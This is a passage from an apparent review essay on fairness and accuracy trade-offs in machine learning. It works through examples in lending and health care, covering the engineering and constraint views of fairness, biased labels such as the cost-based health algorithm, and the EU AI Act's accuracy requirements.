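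But by extrapolating the trend, they estimated that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. With the full dataset, the gaps were already about 6 and 8 points, so adding records had already produced most of its benefit.

The remaining gap was probably due in part to missing information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were 54% and 46%. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help.

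Results from a hospital dataset were similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. Some gaps between ethnic groups shrank as they added training data. But white patients, who made up 71% of the sample, didn't have the lowest error, so group size alone can't explain the gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups. The researchers identified where the model was failing but only suggested what a hospital might measure next.

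### Objections to the premise, and to the remedy

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams cite the field's vocabulary as a sign that researchers assume fairness and accuracy conflict. Researchers routinely calculate the "cost of fairness", for example, when they could just as well calculate the cost of accuracy, and this wording treats fairness as the goal that needs justifying.

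They also argue that measuring the trade-off can be circular. Suppose a bank's records wrongly mark Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that contradicts those records will count as less accurate, even where it is right. Researchers who then measure a trade-off between fairness and accuracy are comparing fairness with how closely the model reproduces past unfairness.

This is a good argument where the labels are wrong, but a much weaker one where they are correct. It also applies to the optimistic results, because Elzayn and Goldin's mean squared error uses the recorded outcomes, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. The identity does support the narrower complaint that researchers shouldn't assume a trade-off for every measure of fairness.

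Cooper and Abrams also object to the data-collection remedy. Collecting more data about the group that a model serves badly often means collecting more about people whom governments and companies already watch closely. Their examples include Black activists in the United States and Muslims after the attacks of September 2001. The better-served group doesn't have to provide extra data. Disclosing gender identity is also riskier for transgender people than for others.

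They suggest treating surveillance as a constraint and asking whether a few well-chosen features would be enough. That fits reasonably well with what Chen and colleagues found, because closing a gap caused by noise requires a particular missing variable rather than more records of the same kind.

### When the inputs suit one group better

Whether fairness requires anyone to accept worse predictions depends on what the inputs reveal about each group. Liang and colleagues turned this into a test. Find the single model that makes the fewest errors for group A, then the one that makes the fewest for group B. If each group does better than the other under its own best model, the inputs are group-balanced. If one group does better under both models, they are group-skewed. (This has nothing to do with balance between scores.)

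Some invented error rates show why it matters:

| | Model best for A | Model best for B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced inputs | A 10%, B 20% | A 20%, B 10% |
| Group-skewed inputs | A 10%, B 20% | A 12%, B 18% |

With the balanced inputs, the bank can move gradually from A's best model to B's, and at some point the two groups' error rates must be equal. Each step lowers B's errors and raises A's, so the bank has to decide whose errors matter more, but it never has a reason to make both groups worse off. With the skewed inputs, B's error rate is still 6 points higher than A's even under B's best model. Narrowing the gap further requires moving away from that model, which raises B's errors and raises A's even faster.

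Liang and colleagues proved that someone who cares enough about the gap between two groups' error rates would choose to raise both rates to narrow it if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. People who regard such levelling down as pointless can reject it whether or not the inputs are skewed.

One source of skew is the difference in noise that Chen and colleagues described. The inputs are skewed if the same features predict repayment in the same way for both groups but less reliably for B, and balanced if they predict it equally reliably but in different ways. For linear models with both kinds of difference, Fallah and colleagues showed that the inputs are still balanced as long as using the harder group's best model would raise the easier group's error by at least the difference in noise between them.

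Liang and colleagues then examined two health datasets. The first covered 48,784 Black and white patients, and the task was predicting who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. Under the best model for Black patients, the error rates were 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. Under the best model for white patients, they were 4.9% and 1.8%. The inputs were skewed because white patients had the lower error rate under both models, and along most of the frontier the only way to narrow the gap was to make predictions worse for both groups.

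Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of measure. A model that predicted no serious illness for anyone would be wrong about 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, only because a larger share of the Black patients were seriously ill.

The second dataset had 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes, and the task was to predict whether they would be readmitted. Error rates were about 39% for both women and men, whether the model used was the best one for women or the best one for men, so there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy. However, the predictions weren't very good for either group.

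In the same theory, a regulator may prefer to give a model less information. Regulators often control which inputs a model may use, while someone else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the model. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, both groups have an error rate of 50% without one input. With it, the rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator who cares only about the gap between the groups' error rates would ban the input, even though it lowers both rates.

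If the regulator can treat the groups differently, it can do better by adding noise to the input for the favoured group only, which brings both rates to 40%. The noise doesn't help the other group, but both groups are better off than under a ban. Liang and colleagues apply this result to American universities, which can no longer consider race in admissions. A university that cares a great deal about equality could previously have used test scores differently for different groups, but it may now have a reason to ignore the scores as well.

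### Finding the frontier with limited data

All these frontiers assume that the developer knows the whole population. Fallah and colleagues explain why a lender that has to estimate its model from a sample can shift errors from one group to the other while its overall loss barely changes.

The lender's target is the model that minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors. Near that minimum, a small mistake in the model hardly increases the sum. The same mistake can change each group's own error rate much more, usually upwards for one group and downwards for the other, because neither rate is at its own minimum. In large samples, the increase in the weighted sum shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, but the shift between groups shrinks only with the square root of that number, so 100 times as much data would cut the increase to about a hundredth and the shift to about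 a tenth. A lender that monitored only the weighted sum could easily miss the shift between groups.

It also means that part of a gap in a deployed model may come from an unlucky sample rather than being necessary for accuracy. Fallah and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, estimation error leaves any given group better off than the lender intended nearly half the time. The two groups can't both gain at once, because the weighted sum never improves on the target.

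Because both groups share one model, data from either can help both, so collecting more records from the group that the model serves worse isn't always the most efficient choice. If the lender already knows how income and other characteristics are distributed in each group, it should sample more heavily from a group whose errors it weights more, whose outcomes are noisier, or whose characteristics vary more. If it doesn't know those distributions, and default depends on very different things in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each, even if it weights one group's errors more. These rules come from worst-case bounds for linear models and assume that every record costs the same to collect.

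## Ethical requirements as part of engineering or as limits set from outside

A bank that knew its whole frontier would still have to choose a model from it, and might not think of fairness as its job. On what can be called the engineering view, a system that fails some of its users is badly made, like a bridge that holds cars but not lorries. On the constraint view, a system can be well made and still unfair, because fairness is a social goal that limits what engineers may do.

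The difference affects who has to justify what. The developer has to explain a gap between groups if it is a defect. If closing the gap is instead a social goal that reduces accuracy, the people who want it closed have to say how much accuracy they would give up.

### Varshney's account of safety

Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM, has given one of the more precise versions of the engineering view. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) used a definition from safety engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harm.

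- Harm is an unwanted outcome whose cost to people exceeds some threshold of severity. A bad film recommendation is not a harm in this sense, but a wrong diagnosis can be.
- Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known.
- Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the probabilities, for lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain.

Ordinary training minimises average error on past cases, so it deals only with risk. The past cases may come from a different population than the people the model is used on. Some kinds of people may be so rare in the data that the model's predictions about them depend on its built-in assumptions. A system that makes only a few decisions can also do much worse than its long-run average.

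The usual measures of error also don't account for how much a mistake matters. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney pointed out that a typical spam filter treats hiding your boss's urgent message as no worse than hiding a trivial one.

Varshney and Alemzadeh matched four traditional safety strategies with methods in machine learning:

| Strategy | Elsewhere in engineering | In machine learning |
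|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Helium instead of hydrogen in an airship | Models that people can read, using only features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A boiler wall thicker than necessary | A limit on how much worse results may be under other conditions, or for a protected group |
| Safe fail | A switch that stops the train if the driver lets go | A model that declines to predict and passes the case to a person |
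| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Open data and code that outsiders can inspect |

One approach treats fairness as a safety reserve. It requires that the expected harm to a protected group, divided by the expected harm to everyone else, not exceed a limit such as 5/4, which is based on the four-fifths rule.

The bank's original model makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in each group, so if all mistakes are equally harmful, the ratio is 1 and the model passes. But a loan that the borrower can't repay may do the borrower more harm than a wrongful refusal, and the bank can't determine how much more from any amount of test data. If such a loan does three times as much harm, the total harm is 360 in group A (120 + 3 × 80) and 480 in group B (60 + 3 × 140), so the ratio is 1.33 and the model fails. If it does twice as much, the ratio is 1.21 and the model passes.

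Varshney says practitioners should find out what society values and encode it in the loss function, the measure of how bad a model's mistakes are, which training minimises. He was less sure how far the idea extends, and ended his talk by asking the audience whether safety and ethics are the same thing. One reason to doubt it is that his definition of safety covers only harms above a severity threshold, so a news site that serves one group slightly worse than another might be unfair but probably wouldn't be unsafe.

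Fairness can still involve trade-offs when it is treated as part of engineering. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may score lower on standard tests, but think the reduction in uncertainty makes up for it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, reviewed 159 studies and grouped fairness with privacy, safety and security as non-functional requirements, meaning requirements on how well software works rather than on what it does. Security often makes software slower and more expensive, but few engineers conclude that it is outside their job.

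Clara Higuera, who leads responsible AI work at the bank BBVA, made a similar case in a talk covered by InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). She opened with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. She argued that many such failures begin with design choices, such as training data that don't represent the people affected or tests that can't detect bias. She wanted engineers to treat fairness as rigorously as reliability, while keeping governance in place.

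### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the need. A system can pass verification and still fail validation.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma and the specification requires 99% accuracy. A program that always answers "no melanoma" would pass verification with 99.8% accuracy, but anyone who asked what the app was for would reject it because it never detects a cancer.

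Many complaints that a system is unfair are complaints about how it was tested. If a supplier tests facial recognition mostly on white faces, the test may confirm the specified accuracy but reveal little about how well the system will work in a racially mixed city. In this case, fairness is compatible with accuracy on the people the system will be used on, and conflicts only with accuracy on a badly chosen test.

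### Why no threshold is free of values

Some philosophers go further and argue that even a carefully chosen specification contains value judgments. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the classic statement of this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we need much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

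The same reasoning gives an exact rule for a model's decision threshold. Suppose a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, and a patient has probability p of being ill. Leaving the patient unmarked has an expected cost of 4 × p. Marking them has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Marking is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. In general:

Best threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

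A threshold of 50% maximises plain accuracy, but using it means counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad. A developer who only wants the most accurate melanoma detector has therefore made that judgement, probably without meaning to.

The formula also does not specify whose losses to count. In lending, the false alarm is a loan that goes bad. If a bad loan loses the bank four times what a good one earns, the bank should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. That calculation includes only the bank's money. Including what reliable applicants lose when they are refused would lower the threshold, and including the harm that default does to borrowers would raise it.

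Rudner argued that a scientist who states a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is what the scientist says it is. This was his response to the suggestion, applied here to machine learning, that a model can report only a probability and leave the threshold to somebody else. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's version of the argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

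In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument from inductive risk to machine learning. She rejects the idea that values enter only through the data and the final decision, while the design in between is neutral. She reads the fairness disputes over tools that predict reoffending as instances of the same argument.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising mean squared error gives everyone their true probability given the inputs, which is the same however bad anyone thinks each kind of mistake is. Apart from the choice of inputs, most of the value judgment would then be in the threshold. With limited data or a rigid model, the scores will be wrong for some people, and the choice of loss function affects which people. Real developers never have unlimited data, so Johnson's claim seems right in practice, even if it is harder to defend in the idealised case.

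Research findings carry the same kind of risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge in which models did poorly at forecasting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could misdirect public money.

The argument undermines the assumption that accuracy is a neutral measure of what is lost by meeting other requirements, but it doesn't settle whether fairness belongs to engineering. A court can set a 20% threshold for everybody, state openly how much weight it gives each kind of error, and still have very unequal false positive rates between groups.

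### Fairness as a constraint that society chooses

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, defended the constraint view in their 2019 book *The Ethical Algorithm*. *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics*, a 2020 review in strategy+business, illustrates this view with a credit card company that wants to find customers who won't default. Without restrictions, the company's model will use any information that improves its predictions, including age, race and postcode. Restricting the model protects privacy and treats groups more equally, but makes the predictions worse. Kearns and Roth describe accuracy and ethics as "sliding scales that are under our control".

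The review proposes fixing algorithms "from the inside", by writing the social goal into the training problem, instead of relying on outside inspectors. The decision about how much fairness to require comes from outside, and the review considers it a job for leaders rather than engineers.

The mathematical form is constrained optimization:

Minimise error(h), subject to gap(h) ≤ ε

In the constraint gap(h) ≤ ε, h is the model, gap(h) is its unfairness by whatever measure people have chosen, and ε is the largest gap they will tolerate. Society or management sets ε, and engineers look for the best h within that limit.

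For the bank with perfect information, let ε be the largest allowed difference in approval rates. If ε is 30 percentage points or more, the bank can use the perfect model. The best possible accuracy falls to 95% at 20 points, 90% at 10 points and 85% at zero. Below 30 points, each one-point reduction in ε lowers the best possible accuracy by half a point, and whoever sets ε can see this loss before deciding.

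Developers often use a penalty instead, and minimise error(h) + λ × gap(h), where λ is the weight on fairness. In this example, the best model keeps the whole 30-point gap with any λ below 0.5 and closes it completely with any λ above 0.5, so a bank that wanted to reduce the gap to only 10 points would have to set that limit directly.

The two views clearly differ over a case that Kearns and Roth discuss, in which Amazon disbanded a team after discovering that its model for rating engineers' résumés marked down any that contained the word "women's". Kearns and Roth wrote that the bias was "the natural if unexpected outcome" of careful scientists applying rigorous methods. Someone who holds the engineering view would say the methods can't have been that rigorous, since the scientists didn't distinguish predicting Amazon's needs from copying its hiring habits. The engineering view seems better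 here. Unless the word helps predict how well a person writes software, removing its influence needn't reduce any accuracy that Amazon should care about.

### When the specification is sound

A harder test is the perfect loan model, which has correct labels and complete information and approves everyone who would repay. Suppose a city still wants equal approval rates because the difference in base rates stems from housing discrimination. Equalizing approval rates would require 300 wrong predictions.

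A defender of the engineering view could say that the model has no defect, but that concedes that the demand comes from outside engineering. They could instead say that the real need was to repair past injustice, so a specification about repayment was never valid. The second answer is consistent, but it stretches validation to cover anything society might want. "Unfair systems are badly engineered" then becomes true by definition and does not help the bank choose between a gap of 10 points and a gap of zero.

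Varshney and Alemzadeh's ratio causes a problem in a similar case. In the earlier example of noise, the best possible model misjudges 10% of group A and 15% of group B. If all errors are equally harmful, the ratio is 1.5, above the limit of 1.25. Without new information about applicants, the bank can comply only by levelling down, that is, by raising group A's error rate to 12%. Thickening a boiler's wall makes it stronger, but a limit on a ratio can be met by harming the people in the denominator. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's own definition of safety, levelling down would make the system less safe, because it adds expected harm and reduces nobody's uncertainty.

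Their safe-fail strategy is a better option. The bank could send uncertain applications to a loan officer, who could ask for more documents. This would reduce the noise itself, and the bank would use staff time instead of giving up accuracy. An engineer trained to look for defects might think of this sooner than one told only to choose ε.

The main weakness of the constraint view in practice is that real models usually sit inside the frontier, so a developer who begins by asking how much accuracy to give up may sacrifice accuracy for a gain that better data would have provided without that loss. On the frontier, the constraint view is the more useful one, because it makes somebody state what is being given up and take responsibility for it. It is less clear that "society" will make the choice. The strategy+business reviewer was sceptical that company leaders would pick settings that reduced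 their profits.

### What practitioners do about conflicts

In many organisations the choice seems to fall to whoever is building the system. For *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), Sanderson, Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The interviewees picked the three or four ethical principles most relevant to their work from a government list of eight and described how they had dealt with them.

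They reported many tensions, such as between reliability and privacy, because combining people's records to protect privacy also hides detail that a model could use. In many of these cases, the team simply put one principle ahead of the others. Teams seldom brought the people affected together to weigh the options. They tended to assess ethical risks one at a time and only once, even for systems that keep learning.

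One interviewee's team had sometimes chosen an explainable model over a slightly more accurate one that was harder to explain. The interviewee said that at the first meeting with stakeholders, nobody asked about predictive performance. The stakeholders wanted to see the interface and a few patients' risk profiles.

This is a small study of volunteers at one public research agency, and the median interview lasted 37 minutes. It can't show how common these habits are, and a bank or an advertising company might well behave differently.

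*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, compares five ways to settle such conflicts. The crudest is to pick the dominant principle and ignore the rest, which is roughly what many of the interviewees had described. Another is to accept a loss on one principle to reduce some other risk, then add safeguards to limit the damage. For example, a bank might collect customers' face images to prevent fraud and protect them with extra security.

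The other three need more deliberation. Designers can draw a diagram of how each option affects each principle. They can give every option a weighted score, although it is hard to put a number on something like equality. Or they can borrow from medical ethics, where a principle may override another only under six conditions:

1. There is a stronger justification for the principle that wins.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
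3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as possible.
5. Its bad effects are as small as possible.
6. The decision treats everyone affected impartially.

These conditions would rule out some bad fairness interventions. The bank that reached equal approval rates by randomly rejecting 180 approved applicants in group A would fail the third condition, since it could have approved more reliable borrowers in B instead. The conditions help much less in choosing between reasonable options. As Sanderson and colleagues point out, one team might justify its choice by the greatest total benefit and another by the benefit to the worst-off, and they could reach opposite decisions. Sanderson and colleagues propose looking for tensions early, ranking and weighting the principles, and then justifying and documenting the choice. Documentation lets other people challenge the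 choice, though it doesn't make the choice correct.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns much of the engineering view into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing and credit assessment. Article 10, as amended this year and shown on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the groups and places in which the system will operate. Developers must write down what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.

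The Act's preamble justifies these rules on the ground that good data both help a system perform as intended and keep it from becoming a source of discrimination (*Recital 67*, Mishcon de Reya). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls finding and correcting bias a "substantial public interest" and on that ground lets developers process sensitive personal data under strict safeguards.

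Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Developers have to declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions that come with the system. If a system keeps learning in use, the European Commission's text also requires developers to reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future inputs.

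The Act doesn't define "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission, in its request for technical standards, explained accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, as distinct from statistical accuracy. This meaning is closer to validation than to a percentage. They point out that the developer still has to decide which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough. For example, a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups might need to outperform the dermatologist, while one that supports a family doctor might not.

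The Act also requires developers to document accuracy for the relevant groups. For the bank's original model, the entry could be 80% for both A and B. A regulator who saw only those figures wouldn't know that 14% of approved borrowers default in one group and 37% in the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting different metrics separately, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this. In most cases, developers assess their own compliance. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

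None of these duties applies yet. The amendments moved the starting date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that these uses include credit assessment. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the one on accuracy and robustness was still in development. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the hard choices about acceptable errors to developers, and eventually to the authorities that enforce the Act.

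## Whether the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict

As Cooper and Abrams argued, a model that contradicts unfair records can look less accurate than one that repeats them. The loan example shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose 100 of the 300 people in group B who repaid their loans appear in the bank's records as defaulters, perhaps because one branch logged late payments as defaults. Group A's records are correct. A model that perfectly predicts repayment approves all 300, but the bank counts 100 of those approvals as mistakes, so the model's measured accuracy in group B is 90%. A model that reproduces the recording errors approves only 200 of them, and its measured accuracy is 100%.

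The bad records also hide the unfairness. The model that repeats the error turns away a third of B's reliable borrowers and none of A's, but a bank that checked it against the records would find it satisfies equalized odds exactly. The perfect model would appear to fail the same check, with a false positive rate of 12.5% in B (100 of 800) and zero in A.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The same thing happened in American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the tool scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims but not race. Patients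 above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The researchers used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients to compare people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Since a diagnosis depends partly on how often somebody sees a doctor, the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure.

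The gap came from the label, which was the cost of each patient's care. The tool predicted this cost well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, care the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But when Black and white patients had the same number of chronic illnesses, care for the Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score, and a more accurate prediction of cost would not have fixed this.

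To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
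| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The switch is a loss of 4.4 percentage points if we judge the models by cost, but a gain of 4.3 if we judge them by illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues also report a much larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a simulation that replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no one can know in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

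Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

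The tool's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard the cost label made it both less fair and less accurate. Choosing cost still had some basis, because the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs more consistently than health.

### When a fairness constraint repairs the model

Unlike the hospital, a bank might not have a better label available. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead to the right model without anyone correcting the records.

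Their theorem assumes equal base rates, so illustrating it takes a new example. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 past borrowers, half with strong files and half with weak ones. In both groups, 80% of those with strong files repaid, as did 20% of those with weak files. The best model approves the strong files and rejects the weak ones, and is right 80% of the time. But the bank's records wrongly list 40% of B's repayers as defaulters. Of B's 500 borrowers with strong files, 400 repaid, but the records show only 240 repayments and 260 defaults.

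| Model | Mistakes according to the records | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves strong files in A and nobody in B | 500 | 700 |
| Approves strong files in both groups | 520 | 400 |
| Approves nobody | 800 | 1,000 |

Ordinary training chooses the model with the fewest recorded mistakes, and that model rejects everyone in B. Equal opportunity rules it out because its true positive rate is 80% in A and zero in B. Rejecting everyone in A as well would satisfy the constraint, but it would add 300 recorded mistakes there. The best remaining choice is to approve strong files in both groups. Accuracy measured against the records drops from 75% to 74%, while real accuracy rises from 65% to 80%.

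This works because the errors fall at random among B's repayers. The records contain too few repayers from B, but 80% of them have strong files, as in group A. The theorem also assumes that the best model has the same error rate in both groups and that data are unlimited. Group A has to be large enough for mistakes there to outweigh the misleading records. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best model's error rate is below a third, the method works as long as the records label some of B's repayers correctly. Under the same conditions, it also works when some of B's repayers are missing from the data.

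Equalized odds would reject the best model in this example, because the model's false positive rate in the records is 20% in A and 37% in B. Demographic parity would lead to the right model here, since mislabelling people doesn't change how many have strong files. Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate, and it does fail when repayers are missing from B's data, because the best model then approves a smaller share of the people left there.

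Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), found something similar in simulations with demographic parity. They generated data in which the true outcome was unrelated to group membership, then added labels biased against one group. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate when scored on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

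They also tried COMPAS data without making base rates equal, treating the recorded outcomes as true before adding bias. Fairness reduced accuracy at first and improved it only once the added bias was large. In another experiment, they removed some of one group's positive cases from the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on those data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group.

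*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model is fair and meets a robustness condition. The fairness condition is a big assumption, because people often disagree about whether the most accurate model is fair.

### Noisier inputs with correct labels

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei, Varshney and colleagues (2019) proved a result that sounds much the same, but they started by assuming that the labels are correct and that the inputs are less informative about the disadvantaged group.

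In their example, the input is an exam score. In the advantaged group, negatives average 0 and positives average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the labels are harder to tell apart. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is positive. The most accurate cutoffs are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cutoffs, the model misses 2.3% of positives in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but raises that group's total error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

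Dutta and colleagues proved that there is always an "ideal" population for which the fair cutoff is also the most accurate. In this example, negatives in the disadvantaged group of that population average 0, as they do in the other group. But the ideal population isn't unique, and the proof gives no reason to think that real applicants resemble it. A decision maker who uses the lower cutoff on the actual applicants will make more mistakes.

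Like Chen and colleagues, they found that new information about each person can reduce such errors. In the example, adding a fairly weak second test lowers the disadvantaged group's error to 5.7%.

### Cofone's argument against a general trade-off

The legal scholar Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that problems like the one with the health care tool are everywhere. For example, an employer wants to know who will be a good employee but has no data on that, so its model predicts who resembles the people the employer hired before. A fairness intervention that makes the model worse at predicting past hiring may make it better at finding good employees. Cofone concludes that fairness and accuracy have no general trade-off, because every outcome a model predicts is a stand-in for something else.

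He accepts that one can exist when three conditions hold:

1. The definition of fairness does not itself refer to accuracy, as equalized odds does.
2. The outcome closely tracks what the decision maker cares about.
3. The outcome is not biased.

Cofone gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer and learns from biopsy results. If lighter-skinned patients have more melanomas, demographic parity would force the model to miss some of their cancers or send darker-skinned patients for needless biopsies. He thinks such cases are uncommon.

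The argument refutes the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy. A drop in measured accuracy does not prove that decisions got worse, and anyone who cites such a drop as evidence should have to defend the choice of label.

But Cofone's first condition is wrong. A fairness standard that refers to error rates can still increase errors, because two groups can have the same rate of mistakes without that rate being low. Equal opportunity increases errors in Dutta and colleagues' example, where the labels are correct.

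A stand-in can also be imperfect without being biased against the disadvantaged group. If a bank loses payment records at random in both groups, closing a gap in approvals doesn't correct those errors. It is also hard to say how uncommon sound labels are. Cofone mentions credit scoring, where equal approval rates can lead to more defaults if the model relies on good financial indicators. His main evidence of biased labels comes from arrests, which are also the recorded outcome in the COMPAS data. A companion article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025), reports empirical evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions when outcomes are biased.

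### Correcting a bias that isn't there

The true outcome is often unknown, which is a difficulty for all of these arguments for a constraint. Suppose the records in the example of strong and weak files are right, and people in B with strong files do repay less often. The data are identical, so equal opportunity leads to the same model as before. That model now makes 520 real mistakes, compared with 500 without the constraint. The bank can't tell from its data whether the constraint has prevented 300 mistakes or added 20.

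With those numbers, a bank that thought there was even a small chance of mislabelling might reasonably take the risk. But suppose the records showed only 120 repayments among B's strong files. Approving those files would prevent 300 mistakes if the records had mislabelled 70% of B's repayers, but would add 260 if the records were right. Cofone concedes in a footnote that a fairness adjustment can correct too much or too little.

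Other ways of repairing labels do not avoid the problem. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a way to reweight biased data so that training on it is equivalent to training on unbiased labels, but only under certain assumptions about how the bias arose. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) warns that results on real data need careful interpretation because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

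Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. This is a good reason to use the assumption for those crimes, but it is weak support for using it for loans, where differences in wealth could well produce real differences in repayment.

### Tests in which researchers knew the truth

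A few datasets contain both biased and unbiased labels. Lenders and Calders made one in 2023 by taking students' real exam results and asking people who had been primed to be biased against male students to predict who would pass. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used these data to test a method in which the developer specifies how they think the bias arose. The method had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, than other fairness methods when tested against the real exam results, but the other methods wrongly looked better when tested against the biased predictions. It did less well than it had in simulations, probably because the data contained other biases that it did not model.

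*ABCFair* (2024) compared several fairness methods on school performance data with two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

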